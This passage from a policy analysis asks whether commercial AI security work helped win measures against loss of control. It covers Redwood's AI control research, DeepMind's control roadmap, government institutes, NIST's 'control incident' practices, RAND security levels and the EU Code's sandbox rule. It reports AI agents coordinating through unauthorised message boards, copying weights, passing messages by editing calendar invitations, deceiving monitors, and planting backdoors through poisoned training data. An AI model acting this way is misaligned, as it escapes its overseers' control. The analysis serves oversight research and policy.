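As in the Hugging Face investigation, the answer to the first of the five questions is no, because donors paid for Redwood's work. According to Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research*, Coefficient Giving gave Redwood more than $25 million between 2021 and 2023. Martin and Mercer worked at a university and a research institute. Companies do pay for protection against human insiders, but control researchers did not get a hearing through that work.

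Redwood Research did gain access to Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which it advises on risks from misalignment, according to its *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*. It also openly asked for measures aimed specifically at catastrophe, because the purpose of control is to limit the harm from a scheming AI. Nothing suggests that it waited to earn enough trust before asking.

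DeepMind adopted such measures, though they are only weakly binding. Flynn said a significant part of the roadmap was already in place, including work on access control and detection. But the roadmap is labelled version 0.1, and no outsider can enforce it. DeepMind hopes to merge it into its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's voluntary policy on severe risks.

The roadmap has not satisfied Redwood either. In November 2026, Alek Westover and Adam Kaufman argued on the Redwood Research blog that DeepMind's safety reports for its Gemini 4 models did not demonstrate a low risk of losing control. Shlegeris had already told 80,000 Hours that researchers knew of about 40 useful measures, none of which seemed very hard, but that he had "updated drastically downward" on how many of these measures companies had the time or appetite for.

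The timing suggests that someone influenced DeepMind's decision. The company published its roadmap a month before the Hugging Face hack became public, and Miami Herald's *Google DeepMind prepares for risk of AI agents going rogue* notes that nothing in the roadmap is tied to a security incident at DeepMind, so a scandal can't explain the decision. The roadmap's title also uses Redwood's term for its field, as we would expect if Redwood had influenced the company.

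But DeepMind had its own safety team, whose leader presented the roadmap, and that team may have mattered more than any outsider. DeepMind also had commercial reasons to act, since its work on controls could help it sell agents. eWeek advised businesses to judge AI agents by how easily they could be monitored, limited and stopped. Commercial demand would explain the monitor for Gemini Spark better than it would explain the plans to detect sabotage of safety research, because few customers would ask for that.

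DeepMind would therefore probably have adopted some of these measures without Redwood, but perhaps later or with less attention to deliberate sabotage. Redwood's research was harder to replace than the insider-threat comparison, which Martin and Mercer had published before Shlegeris gave his talk. Martin and Mercer could explain why a company should monitor its agents, but Redwood had spent years studying whether safeguards would still work against a model trying to defeat them.

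This route to adoption used the language of commercial security but did not require anyone to spend years selling security. It still needed people who understood security, and Shlegeris told his audience in 2025 that AI control would not follow automatically from existing practice. He invited insider-threat specialists to apply their expertise to AI control. A security engineer who accepted would use her commercial experience for catastrophic-risk work without first winning influence over a customer.

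## Relationships with government security agencies

A government could enforce a plan like Google DeepMind's control roadmap, and its security agencies already deal with spies, sabotage and stolen secrets. If security work leads government officials to listen to safety-motivated people, those officials will most likely be in these agencies.

### Two institutes with new names

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office. It would not deal with bias or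 freedom of speech. But Kyle said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

Critics disagreed. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) objected that every harm on the new list had a human perpetrator. It compared this focus to worrying about who is flying a plane while ignoring whether the plane works.

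Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) answered part of this criticism in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He wrote that other programmes in his department would deal with bias, and that the country must not ignore risks "from the models themselves". Loss of control therefore stayed within the institute's remit, although the press release had not mentioned it.

America went further on 3 June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The new centre would test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for hidden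 malicious behaviour, but only in the AI systems of America's adversaries. Lutnick did not mention that an American model might escape its developer's control.

MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is more hopeful and treats the change as the old mission continuing under a new name. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order directed agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence".

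### Whether work on loss of control survived

In Britain, working on commercially demanded AI security did win influence for catastrophic-risk measures. On 30 November 2026, the AI Security Institute published its two directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The directors believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their judgement that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

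The directors were worried about AI systems that help to build their successors. If such systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and any mistakes those systems miss may affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their most powerful models internally for months before release, so governments may learn too late what the models can do. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that the letter drew on three years of the institute's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research groups. The directors acknowledged that many of the figures were the developers' own, and that shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress.

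The institute has also grown. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, it received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. The October 2026 Budget added £120 million. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget also gave £40 million to a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to rogue-agent incidents. The institute's totals don't show how much it spends on loss of control, but the new unit's funding is clearly additional money for that problem.

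The American centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that a director hired in April 2026 lost the job within days and that the next one resigned after a few months. By November the centre had stopped publishing its regular assessments of models.

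Both governments had adopted the language of security, but only one had provided much funding. Renaming an institute may protect it from hostile politicians without making it more able to do its work.

### What the American agencies wrote together

Despite these troubles, the American centre helped to write a document on loss of control. On 16 October 2026 its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the document, which lists ten practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. The centre's partners were the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government secrets, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks.

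The practices concern what the agencies call an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break through the limits its operator has set. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) contrasts this, where the AI system is the source of the harm, with an ordinary cybersecurity incident, where a computer system is the target.

The word "uninstructed" excludes prompt injection. If a malicious email made an agent forward a company's files, the agent would be following the attacker's instructions, so the agencies would not treat the attack as the main cause of a control incident. They would treat the agent's behavior as the main cause if it copied its own weights to an outside server because that helped it finish a task. The document therefore covers the part of agent security that most research on hijacking leaves out.

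Several of the practices are specific to catastrophic risks, or nearly so. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies advise companies to watch any channel through which someone could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored, and to bring in independent auditors. The practices also include planning to shut agents down if the monitoring fails, starting or resuming training only when senior leaders accept the risk, and reporting control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA. All of this is voluntary, apart from reports that existing law already requires.

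ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the document to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to include AI in its guidance on responding to incidents, and to a workshop in May 2026. Both came before the Hugging Face hack, though the hack may still explain why the agencies concentrated on agents that break out of tests.

### How outsiders reached the agencies

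A NIST consortium's task group on monitoring and containing agents commented on the October practices. Commercial security work might win a place in such a group, but the agencies have not credited any particular proposal to a security company.

Scale AI is a clearer example of a commercial tie. The company, which sells data and testing to AI developers, began a research partnership with the American institute in February 2025, before the institute was renamed. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the first result, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem. The questions, such as how to synthesise a substance, have both legitimate and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous.

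DualChem could help the government judge how much a model would assist someone making a chemical weapon, which few ordinary customers need to know. Scale, a company with commercial customers, therefore gained a government partnership and used it for work on catastrophic risk. However, Scale is a doubtful example of a safety-motivated group, and DualChem measures the danger without protecting against it. Gray Swan's competitions similarly gave both institutes data on hijacked agents, and governments have used tools from the AI security company Irregular.

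People have reached the institutes without selling anything. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's non-profit board, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024 because of his alignment research. Independent groups' work also reached a prime minister, because their data informed the letter to Burnham.

Kyle wrote that the British institute would build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cybersecurity, and that the institute worked closely with the defence ministry's science laboratory to assess what models can do in dangerous areas of science. He did not name a joint project with the NCSC or any result of working with it. In its best-known warning about AI, the NCSC told Britain to prepare for a more conventional threat, an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years.

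In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after America's nuclear weapons, had built a filter to detect dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. The filter is in use and targets a specific catastrophic risk, but Anthropic gained access to the agency by developing a frontier model that the agency wanted to examine. A company selling defences against prompt injection would have had much less to offer the agency.

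### What security language can ask for

People who have never worked in security can still use its language to make their case. Mahmood (2026) does this in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, written for the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank closely aligned with President Trump. He opens by promising that AI agents will make companies more productive, government more efficient and American soldiers "more lethal". He then argues that fear of insecure agents is delaying these benefits, so better security would speed up adoption. This argument gives readers who would resist a call to slow AI down little reason to object.

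Mahmood then discusses hijacked agents, agents that misbehave on their own, and model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model by tampering with its training data. A poisoned model may behave normally until it encounters a trigger. In one experiment he cites, 250 documents were enough to plant such a trigger in a model with 13 billion parameters. He fears that China could give an American model a secret loyalty to Beijing.

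Testing a model for secret loyalties is much like testing it for misalignment, because in both cases the model may hide its aims. The developer doesn't need to know whether a spy or an accident of training is to blame. Someone who cares only about China could therefore support research that also helps to detect scheming.

The table lists some of Mahmood's main requests and how each might help if the model itself were the threat.

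| Request | Reason he gives | Use against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| About $50 million a year for research on AI control, robustness and how models work internally | Agents should obey a chain of command, as soldiers do | High, because control research assumes the model may be hostile |
| Minimum security standards for all large developers, including audits before release | Foreign governments may steal or sabotage models | High if auditors look for hidden aims of any origin |
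| Monitoring of the agents that developers use internally | A hijacked agent could corrupt the next model | High, provided the monitor doesn't look only for signs of an outside attacker |
| Legal protection for staff who report security flaws | Companies discourage their staff from speaking out | Moderate, depending on whether the law covers failures of control |
| Attack exercises led by the NSA | The agency can imitate foreign spies realistically | Low unless the testers also treat the model as an attacker |

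The research money alone would be five times the American centre's annual budget. Mahmood justifies it with the familiar argument that companies spend too little on research that benefits everyone.

Mahmood also wants the Pentagon to buy AI only from developers that protect their models against poisoning. This would give developers a commercial reason to adopt protections that their other customers don't ask for. But the Pentagon no longer buys from every frontier developer, which is one reason he wants Congress to set minimum standards for all of them.

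The AI Action Plan is better evidence than a brief, which shows only what its author expects to persuade readers. As Mahmood points out, the plan directed government bodies to invest in research on AI control, robustness and the inner workings of models. The White House published it the month after Lutnick had removed "safety" from the American institute's name, so the administration was willing to support some safety work despite its hostility to the word.

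When the British institute's directors told Burnham plainly that people might lose control of AI, he repeated the warning to Parliament without needing it put in security terms. Security language probably matters most where "safety" has become a partisan word. In 2025, the Center for AI Policy noticed that some Americans took the word to include emotional harm. Trump was still dismissing international guardrails in September 2026, a month before his own agencies published their advice on agents that escape control.

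Like the insider-threat comparison, borrowing the language doesn't require years of security contracts, so its success supports only a narrow version of the claim that commercial AI security work wins influence.

### National advantage and secrecy

Borrowed language may also change what people ask for. Lutnick told the American centre to secure US "dominance" of international AI standards and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. An official with those instructions might support protecting model weights from China but oppose a treaty limiting how fast both countries could develop AI. Mahmood's brief carries a similar risk. He says he wants to make agents safe enough for wider military use, and a reader could accept the military use without insisting on the safeguards.

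He also treats the large share of leading AI researchers who took their first degree in China as evidence of an insider threat. Where someone studied is weak evidence of whether they are a spy, although China's intelligence law does give its government a way to pressure its citizens. A developer that excluded researchers on this basis would lose people who could work on safety.

Secrecy creates a different problem. On 3 August 2026, weeks after rogue agents had broken into companies, the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It disclosed neither the document nor the measures it would use, according to Wang (2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), so outsiders can't tell whether a model that passes has passed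 a demanding test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept the results of powerful AI on faith in institutions alone.

Political control makes this worse. Former officials told reporters that staff at the American centre had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry.

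Supporters of working with security agencies can reply that some secrecy is necessary. A published test for biological weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon, and developers could train their models to pass it. Agencies also have classified knowledge of how foreign spies operate, which no university or charity can replace. And the agencies are sometimes open. The October practices are public and advise companies to publicly disclose control incidents as early as feasible, where appropriate.

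A security institute doesn't have to pursue national advantage either. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham offers the British institute's expertise to other countries and promises to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an agreement that people must keep control of AI. The British example shows that security institutions can work openly on loss of control, but an institute's openness depends on the government it serves. Burnham asked for the directors' letter to be published, and another prime minister could have kept it private.

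### Applying the five questions to governments

Customers paid for some of the work that reached the agencies, including Scale's and Gray Swan's, but not for the British institute's research or Christiano's. Commercial work brought Scale a new partnership, but the people with the clearest influence on measures against loss of control were already inside government or had become known through research.

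Those people did ask for measures aimed specifically at catastrophic risks. The British institute's directors promised draft standards on monitoring advanced models, managing their risks and making automated AI research more transparent. Scale and Gray Swan mainly contributed tests and data.

Most of what governments have adopted on loss of control is voluntary, including the American practices, and so are the standards that the British institute is drafting. Governments still find it easier to legislate for security that customers already want. Burnham's government, for example, plans a law with fines, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill also covers data centres, but it is meant to protect services from attackers, not to stop a developer's own models from escaping control.

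It is hard to say what Burnham would have done without the institute. AI seemed a minor issue for him when he took office in July. In late November, a cyberattack that Burnham said was carried out with AI tools forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thought it had taken both the attack and the directors' letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

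The government announced the institute's extra £120 million on 24 October, a month before the attack, so the attack can't explain that money. The summer's break-ins might explain it, because The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes them as adding to the pressure on governments.

Burnham's response included a review of cyber defences. An attack on a government department gives a prime minister an obvious reason to improve them, but much less reason to propose an international agreement on AI systems that build their successors, which was the directors' main concern. Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before his announcement, so the institute can't take all the credit. But it probably turned general alarm about AI into a specific concern with control.

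Secrecy limits how far this reasoning applies to commercial suppliers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a security contractor has privately persuaded an agency to adopt a catastrophe-specific measure, and that agencies keep 80% of such successes secret. Finding no public evidence of a success would lower the chance only to about 44%. Secrecy would also hide the fact that a contractor had worked with an agency for ten years without ever asking for anything.

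## What safety-motivated people have won in security standards

Standards bodies publish their texts and often their earlier drafts, so outsiders can compare what safety-motivated people asked for with what the drafters wrote. Private advice to a security agency may never become public.

A standard is an agreed description of good practice, such as how to store passwords. A small group writes a draft and seeks consensus, which usually means that no important participant still objects. Outsiders then comment, the group revises the draft, and a standards body or government adopts it. Companies follow the standard voluntarily, or because a law requires it or a customer or insurer expects it.

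Persistence helps in this process. Most participants have other jobs and can't rewrite a long document, so a sentence in the first draft tends to stay in unless somebody objects. Someone who comes to every meeting can propose that sentence and will notice if anyone later removes it.

A standards body has cut text about misaligned AI before. In April 2024, NIST published a draft guide to the risks of generative AI that mentioned misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The final version in July left both out. Anthropic (2026) pointed out the deletion in a submission to NIST in March 2026.

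### RAND's security levels

RAND's five security levels are probably the best-known idea that safety-motivated people have contributed to AI security policy. RAND introduced them in a 2024 report on protecting model weights, which followed an interim report in 2023. Sella Nevo and four RAND colleagues wrote the final report with Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs (now Irregular). They thanked Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, among others.

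In *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk from early 2025, Lahav and Nevo explain how the authors built the scale. The authors reviewed the literature, interviewed about 30 experts, listed 38 ways to attack an AI developer and asked which attackers could manage each one. Almost anyone can buy a $180 USB cable that takes over the computer it is plugged into. At the other extreme, governments read the electromagnetic signals that computers give off for about four decades before a researcher published the method in 1985. Nevo infers that states probably have methods today that nobody else knows about.

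The authors then sorted 167 recommended measures into the five levels. A developer at SL3 should withstand criminals and other non-state attackers, but not states. It would need SL5 to withstand China. Nevo said the scale lets officials without technical expertise take part in the discussion. An official can ask a developer to move from SL3 to SL5 without knowing how to secure a data centre.

That convenience probably helped the levels spread. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic recommended roughly SL4 for more dangerous models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the levels to cover the techniques behind AI models, listing 44 kinds of attack and defining five new levels. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) develops the top level into requirements for AI data centres.

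However, naming a security level is much easier than reaching it. Nevo complained in the talk that companies had not sufficiently addressed many of the report's warnings. Meta, for example, had just announced a critical flaw that could let an attacker run malicious code on servers holding model weights.

The levels owe little to commercial security work. Philanthropic gifts partly fund RAND's research in this area, and Lahav was the only author from a security company. He argued on commercial grounds that developers have valuable property to protect, but also that a thief could strip the safety measures from a stolen model. "You can't be safe if you're not secure," he said. If anything, work on a catastrophic risk helped to build a commercial reputation here, as Irregular's web page *Securing AI Model Weights* advertises its chief executive's part in the report.

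### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to keep the models secure. The Code of Practice describes one way to comply. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos, founder of the safety non-profit SaferAI, called the Code a kind of standard, though technically it isn't one. He said three working groups had produced four drafts in about ten months, and named METR and RAND among the participants.

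The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names nine chairs and vice-chairs for its safety and security chapter, including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about loss of control, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI. In a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, the nine say the Commission appointed them as independent experts to lead the drafting. More than 1,000 organisations and individuals contributed to the whole Code, but these nine were responsible for this chapter's wording.

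Companies that sign the Code have to set a "Security Goal" stating which attackers their defences should stop. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the goal must cover insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. This minimum is close to RAND's SL3. A developer has to include foreign spies only if it expects them, so there is room to argue about what it should expect.

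The Code also covers harm by the model itself. ASIS, a membership body for security managers, lists four requirements that deal with insider threats:

- background checks on people who could reach unreleased model weights
- training in how to recognise and report insider threats
- sandboxes around models, to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out
- checks for tampering with the training data

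An ordinary bank would recognise the first two. The sandbox requirement is specific to catastrophic risk, since few customers would ask a supplier to stop its models from escaping. It also put the insider comparison into a European compliance document almost a year before Google DeepMind published its control roadmap.

It is unclear who first suggested the requirement. The AI Act's preamble had already mentioned models that copy themselves, so the drafters had a legal reason to address the problem, but they still had to choose what companies should do about it. A committee of conventional security specialists might have required only background checks and training.

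HackerOne, a commercial firm that organises bug bounties for other companies, also claims some success. HackerOne's *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* reports that the company commented on drafts of the code, recommending attack testing, ways to disclose flaws, and bug bounties, and that many of its recommendations appear in the final text. This is the company's own account, and others probably asked for the same things. Even if the account is right, HackerOne used its position to promote services it sells.

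Safety groups also worked on the Code after the drafting ended. In August 2025, METR (2025) released a template for a company's safety framework that anyone can copy. The template draws mainly on the chapter, and METR had based an earlier version on the Code's third draft. A company with a small policy team may simply adopt METR's wording.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with binding rules. A developer that refuses to sign must therefore still satisfy the Act another way. That makes the sandbox requirement harder to ignore than a promise in a company's own policy.

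### What NIST asked about AI agents

On 8 January 2026, the American centre then called CAISI asked the public how to secure AI agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) divides the new risks into three kinds: those from attacks such as prompt injection, those from models with deliberately planted backdoors, and those from models that nobody has compromised but that "pursue misaligned objectives".

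A NIST document thus mentioned misalignment again, seven months after the commerce secretary had removed "safety" from the centre's name. None of the submissions can have caused this, because they all came later. The centre's staff, or someone who advised them earlier, must have added the wording.

The request justifies the work mostly on commercial grounds. It warns that insecure agents could undermine consumers' confidence and slow adoption, and more briefly mentions catastrophic harm, such as the development of chemical or biological weapons. In February the centre launched a wider programme with a similar commercial emphasis. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* promises industry-led standards, open protocols for agents, and research on agents' security and identity.

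By the March deadline, NIST had received more than 80 substantive comments. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, found that almost all commenters wanted NIST to extend its existing guidance to agents instead of starting again. Commenters saw prompt injection as the greatest threat. Companies such as Okta, which sells login-management software, wanted each agent to have its own verifiable identity, and trade associations wanted the guidance to stay voluntary.

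*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) is NIST's own account, published in May. Its abstract reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that security worries hold back adoption, but it does not mention misaligned models.

### What two submissions asked for

FLI's submission contains some of the most explicit requests about loss of control. Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, warns of a "synthetic insider threat", an agent that might gradually collect passwords and data without breaking a rule at any step. He argues that an agent clever enough to find its way around a large organisation can also learn how the organisation monitors it.

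Mallah asks NIST to recommend a cap on how many other agents an agent can start without a person's approval. He wants monitors that can shut down an agent automatically, because a human may respond too slowly to an alert. He also wants people with no commercial interest in a system to assess it, and long periods of covert observation to check whether it behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Like others who write for security officials, he adds that these measures would make businesses more willing to adopt agents.

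Anthropic's main request was for NIST to define harm by an agent that nobody had attacked or misused. It pointed out that NIST's guidance covered attackers and people who misuse AI, but had no name for this kind of harm. For example, an agent without access to email might pass on a message by editing a calendar invitation. It would have permission to edit the calendar, so nothing would have malfunctioned in the usual sense. NIST's definition of a cybersecurity incident depends on someone acting without lawful authority, and all seven examples in its incident response guide begin with an attacker.

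The Center for a New American Security also responded to the request, with *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026). The title pairs security with promotion, much as the request does.

### What appeared in October

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the October document, supplied the missing name, "control incident". Its definition covers breaches of "explicit or implicit" limits. The calendar trick breaks a limit the user took for granted, so it could qualify if the consequences were significant. The document also gives examples outside cybersecurity, such as unauthorised payments, which addresses Anthropic's complaint that the old definition dealt mainly with data.

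The match is close and the dates fit, but there are several other possible explanations. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Microsoft had made the same complaint about the old definition. NIST's staff had identified the underlying risk in January. The Hugging Face hack then gave the agencies a case that their existing terms didn't describe.

FLI did less well, although some of its requests have counterparts in the October document. The agencies recommend working with independent auditors, enforcing limits automatically and building ways to terminate an agent quickly. But their ten technical controls do not include a cap on the number of agents. They also recommend testing whether the controls work, which is different from observing a model for months to identify its goals.

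Mallah argued that companies should rely first on fixed rules outside the model, because a clever agent might deceive an AI monitor. NIST would probably have received this request without FLI, since CrowdStrike and the AI company Perplexity also asked for at least one such layer of enforcement, mainly to defend against prompt injection. This supports the overlap view and suggests that safety groups should focus on the requests that companies won't make.

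The incident explains some of the document's details better than any submission does. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) reports that the practices emphasise unreleased models and models running with reduced safeguards. Both conditions resemble those of the summer's failed tests. The agencies also advise developers to limit communication between agents "to prevent unauthorized coordination", and OpenAI's agents had coordinated through unauthorised message boards.

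Before the hack, commercial security specialists had helped to put AI incidents on NIST's agenda. The programme for NIST's May workshop (NIST, 2026) includes a talk by Robert Saul, who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services. Saul writes in his abstract that organisations are deploying AI faster than they are updating their incident plans.

The work businesses had asked for advanced more quietly. In August 2025, NIST proposed sets of security controls for several kinds of AI, including single agents and groups of agents (Campus Technology, *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems*, 2025). A year later, Fisher argued on NIST's blog that agents need a strong identity foundation (*Back to the Future*, 2026). Booth continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Knowing which agent took an action, and for whom,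 would help investigators with a misaligned agent as well as a hijacked one.

On 24 November, NIST opened another document for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). It concerns uplift, the extra ability that an AI system gives its users. Evaluators often measure uplift to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Safety groups that know how to run such tests have an opportunity to influence the final version.

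### The slower committees

Influence is harder to trace in the formal standards bodies, where outsiders can rarely tell who proposed a change to a clause. The European committee CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 writes standards to support the AI Act, mainly for high-risk uses such as hiring. ISO, the international standards organisation, has a similar committee with a broader scope, and ETSI covers telecommunications and security in Europe. National delegations do much of the work in ISO and JTC 21, so a safety group may first have to persuade its own country's delegation.

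OWASP is easier to join. It is a community of security volunteers, best known for its lists of the most serious flaws in software. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the submissions to NIST cited OWASP's list for AI agents and an ISO standard on managing AI. Japan's delegation to ISO's AI committee also sent NIST a comment. A safeguard that enters one of these texts can therefore reach the others, and so can a definition of security that leaves out misaligned models.

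FLI belongs to working groups on AI agents at the World Economic Forum and the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that looks after shared protocols. Mallah says many of the topics in his submission had support in those groups. However, support in a working group doesn't commit any company to act.

Wallsten and Oh Lam worry instead that whichever company's design for agent identity NIST chooses will become the default that everyone else must build on. Several companies are promoting their own designs, and they have a strong reason to pay someone to attend every meeting, while a safety group usually has to ask a donor to fund the same attendance.

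### How much staff time it takes

The time this work took can only be guessed, but it may be small compared with a career in commercial security. Nine people led the EU chapter for about nine months. If each gave half their working time (an invented figure), the total would be about 3.4 person-years, or 0.7% of a year's work by the roughly 500 people in AI safety policy and other non-technical jobs. If RAND's six authors each gave half their time for a year, their report took another three person-years.

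A written submission takes far less time. Three people spending two weeks each would use six person-weeks, so the work of the nine chairs and vice-chairs would have taken as much time as 29 submissions. But the chairs decided what went into the next draft and could ignore submissions.

An engineer who sells security for three years to earn influence would spend almost as much time as all nine chairs and vice-chairs did together. The comparison is somewhat unfair to her, because her work also protects the customers who pay her salary, and Bengio took decades to build his reputation. The Commission also would not have appointed most security engineers to these posts, however much time they offered.

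### Answers to the five questions

The table lists the clearest gains for catastrophe-specific measures, and HackerOne's claim for comparison.

| Text | Clause | Who asked for it | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Sandboxes to stop models copying themselves out | Unclear, but nine appointed experts led the drafting | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
| EU Code of Practice | Practices such as attack testing and bug bounties | HackerOne, probably among others | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
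| Anthropic's 2026 policy | About SL4 for more dangerous models | RAND supplied the scale | Recommendation to the industry |
| NIST's January request | Misaligned models as a security risk | Probably NIST's own staff | None, as it only invites comments |
| October practices | Definition of a control incident | Anthropic and Microsoft had asked for a new definition | Voluntary |
| October practices | Independent auditors | FLI had asked for independent assessment | Voluntary |

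Customers did not pay for most of the work behind these gains. Donors support METR, FLI and RAND's research on the subject. Anthropic and Microsoft are commercial companies, but they spoke as AI developers, not as security suppliers. HackerOne relied on commercial experience, but it isn't a safety-motivated group.

The most valuable new positions were those of the Code's chairs and vice-chairs, who got them through research and policy work. METR and RAND probably got their places in the process the same way. Lahav is a partial exception because he ran a security company, but he was already working with RAND on the interim report in 2023.

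People in these positions openly asked for catastrophe-specific measures, so the answer to the third question is yes. The answer to the fourth depends on the text. A binding law backs the sandbox requirement, while the American practices are voluntary. But Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that NIST's voluntary guidance rarely stays voluntary in effect. Courts may use it to decide whether a company was negligent, and insurers and government buyers may require it. A developer whose agent broke into another company might then have to explain why it had ignored the October practices.

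Many of these measures would probably have appeared in some form anyway. The AI Act would still have required security, and the summer's incidents would still have pushed the American agencies to act. RAND's scale is harder to replace, because Nevo and his colleagues published it before most governments were thinking about stolen weights. Someone else might have produced a similar scale a year or two later, but by then companies would have written their first policies without one. The sandbox requirement also plausibly reflects real influence, since the drafters adopted it a year before the escapes of 2026 made the danger obvious.

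Standards are therefore among the strongest evidence that safety-motivated people can win catastrophe-specific measures, but most of these wins came from grant-funded research and policy work. Commercial security experience still made the texts better. To rank 38 kinds of attack, RAND needed people who knew how attackers work, and it got much of that knowledge through interviews. A security engineer could give such an interview, or review a draft, in a day or two without leaving her job.

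## Whether compliance demands crowd out catastrophe-specific measures

Once a standard exists, customers, insurers and regulators can ask a company to show that it complies. The company then hires an auditor, answers questionnaires or earns a certificate. Much of this is commercial security work, since companies do it partly to win sales. It could help catastrophe-specific measures by bringing security teams more money and staff, but it could also crowd them out by taking up the time of the people who would have introduced them.

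### How a checklist shapes a budget

Suppose an AI developer has ten security engineers. Six handle ordinary defence, three prepare for audits and answer customers' questionnaires, and one is working out how to stop models from tampering with their own monitoring. A large customer then asks for a new certificate, which will occupy one engineer for a year. The head of security knows she will lose the customer's contract without the certificate, and no contract depends on the monitoring project, so she moves its engineer to the certificate. She may still think the project is important, but it has no deadline and her managers won't notice that it has stopped.

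If the contract pays for two more engineers, she can put one on the certificate, keep the monitoring project and have one engineer to spare. Crowding out therefore depends on whether a requirement brings in more resources than it uses.

It also depends on those resources being limited. In the model of developers' safety budgets that supports the diversion thesis, a developer funds every project that earns more than capabilities research would. A certificate makes audit work more profitable in that model but doesn't make any other project less profitable, so nothing gets crowded out. Someone who relies on that model can't also assume that compliance displaces other security work. They could reply that money is flexible but skilled people and managers' attention are not, at least for a year or two.

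### What an ordinary audit leaves out

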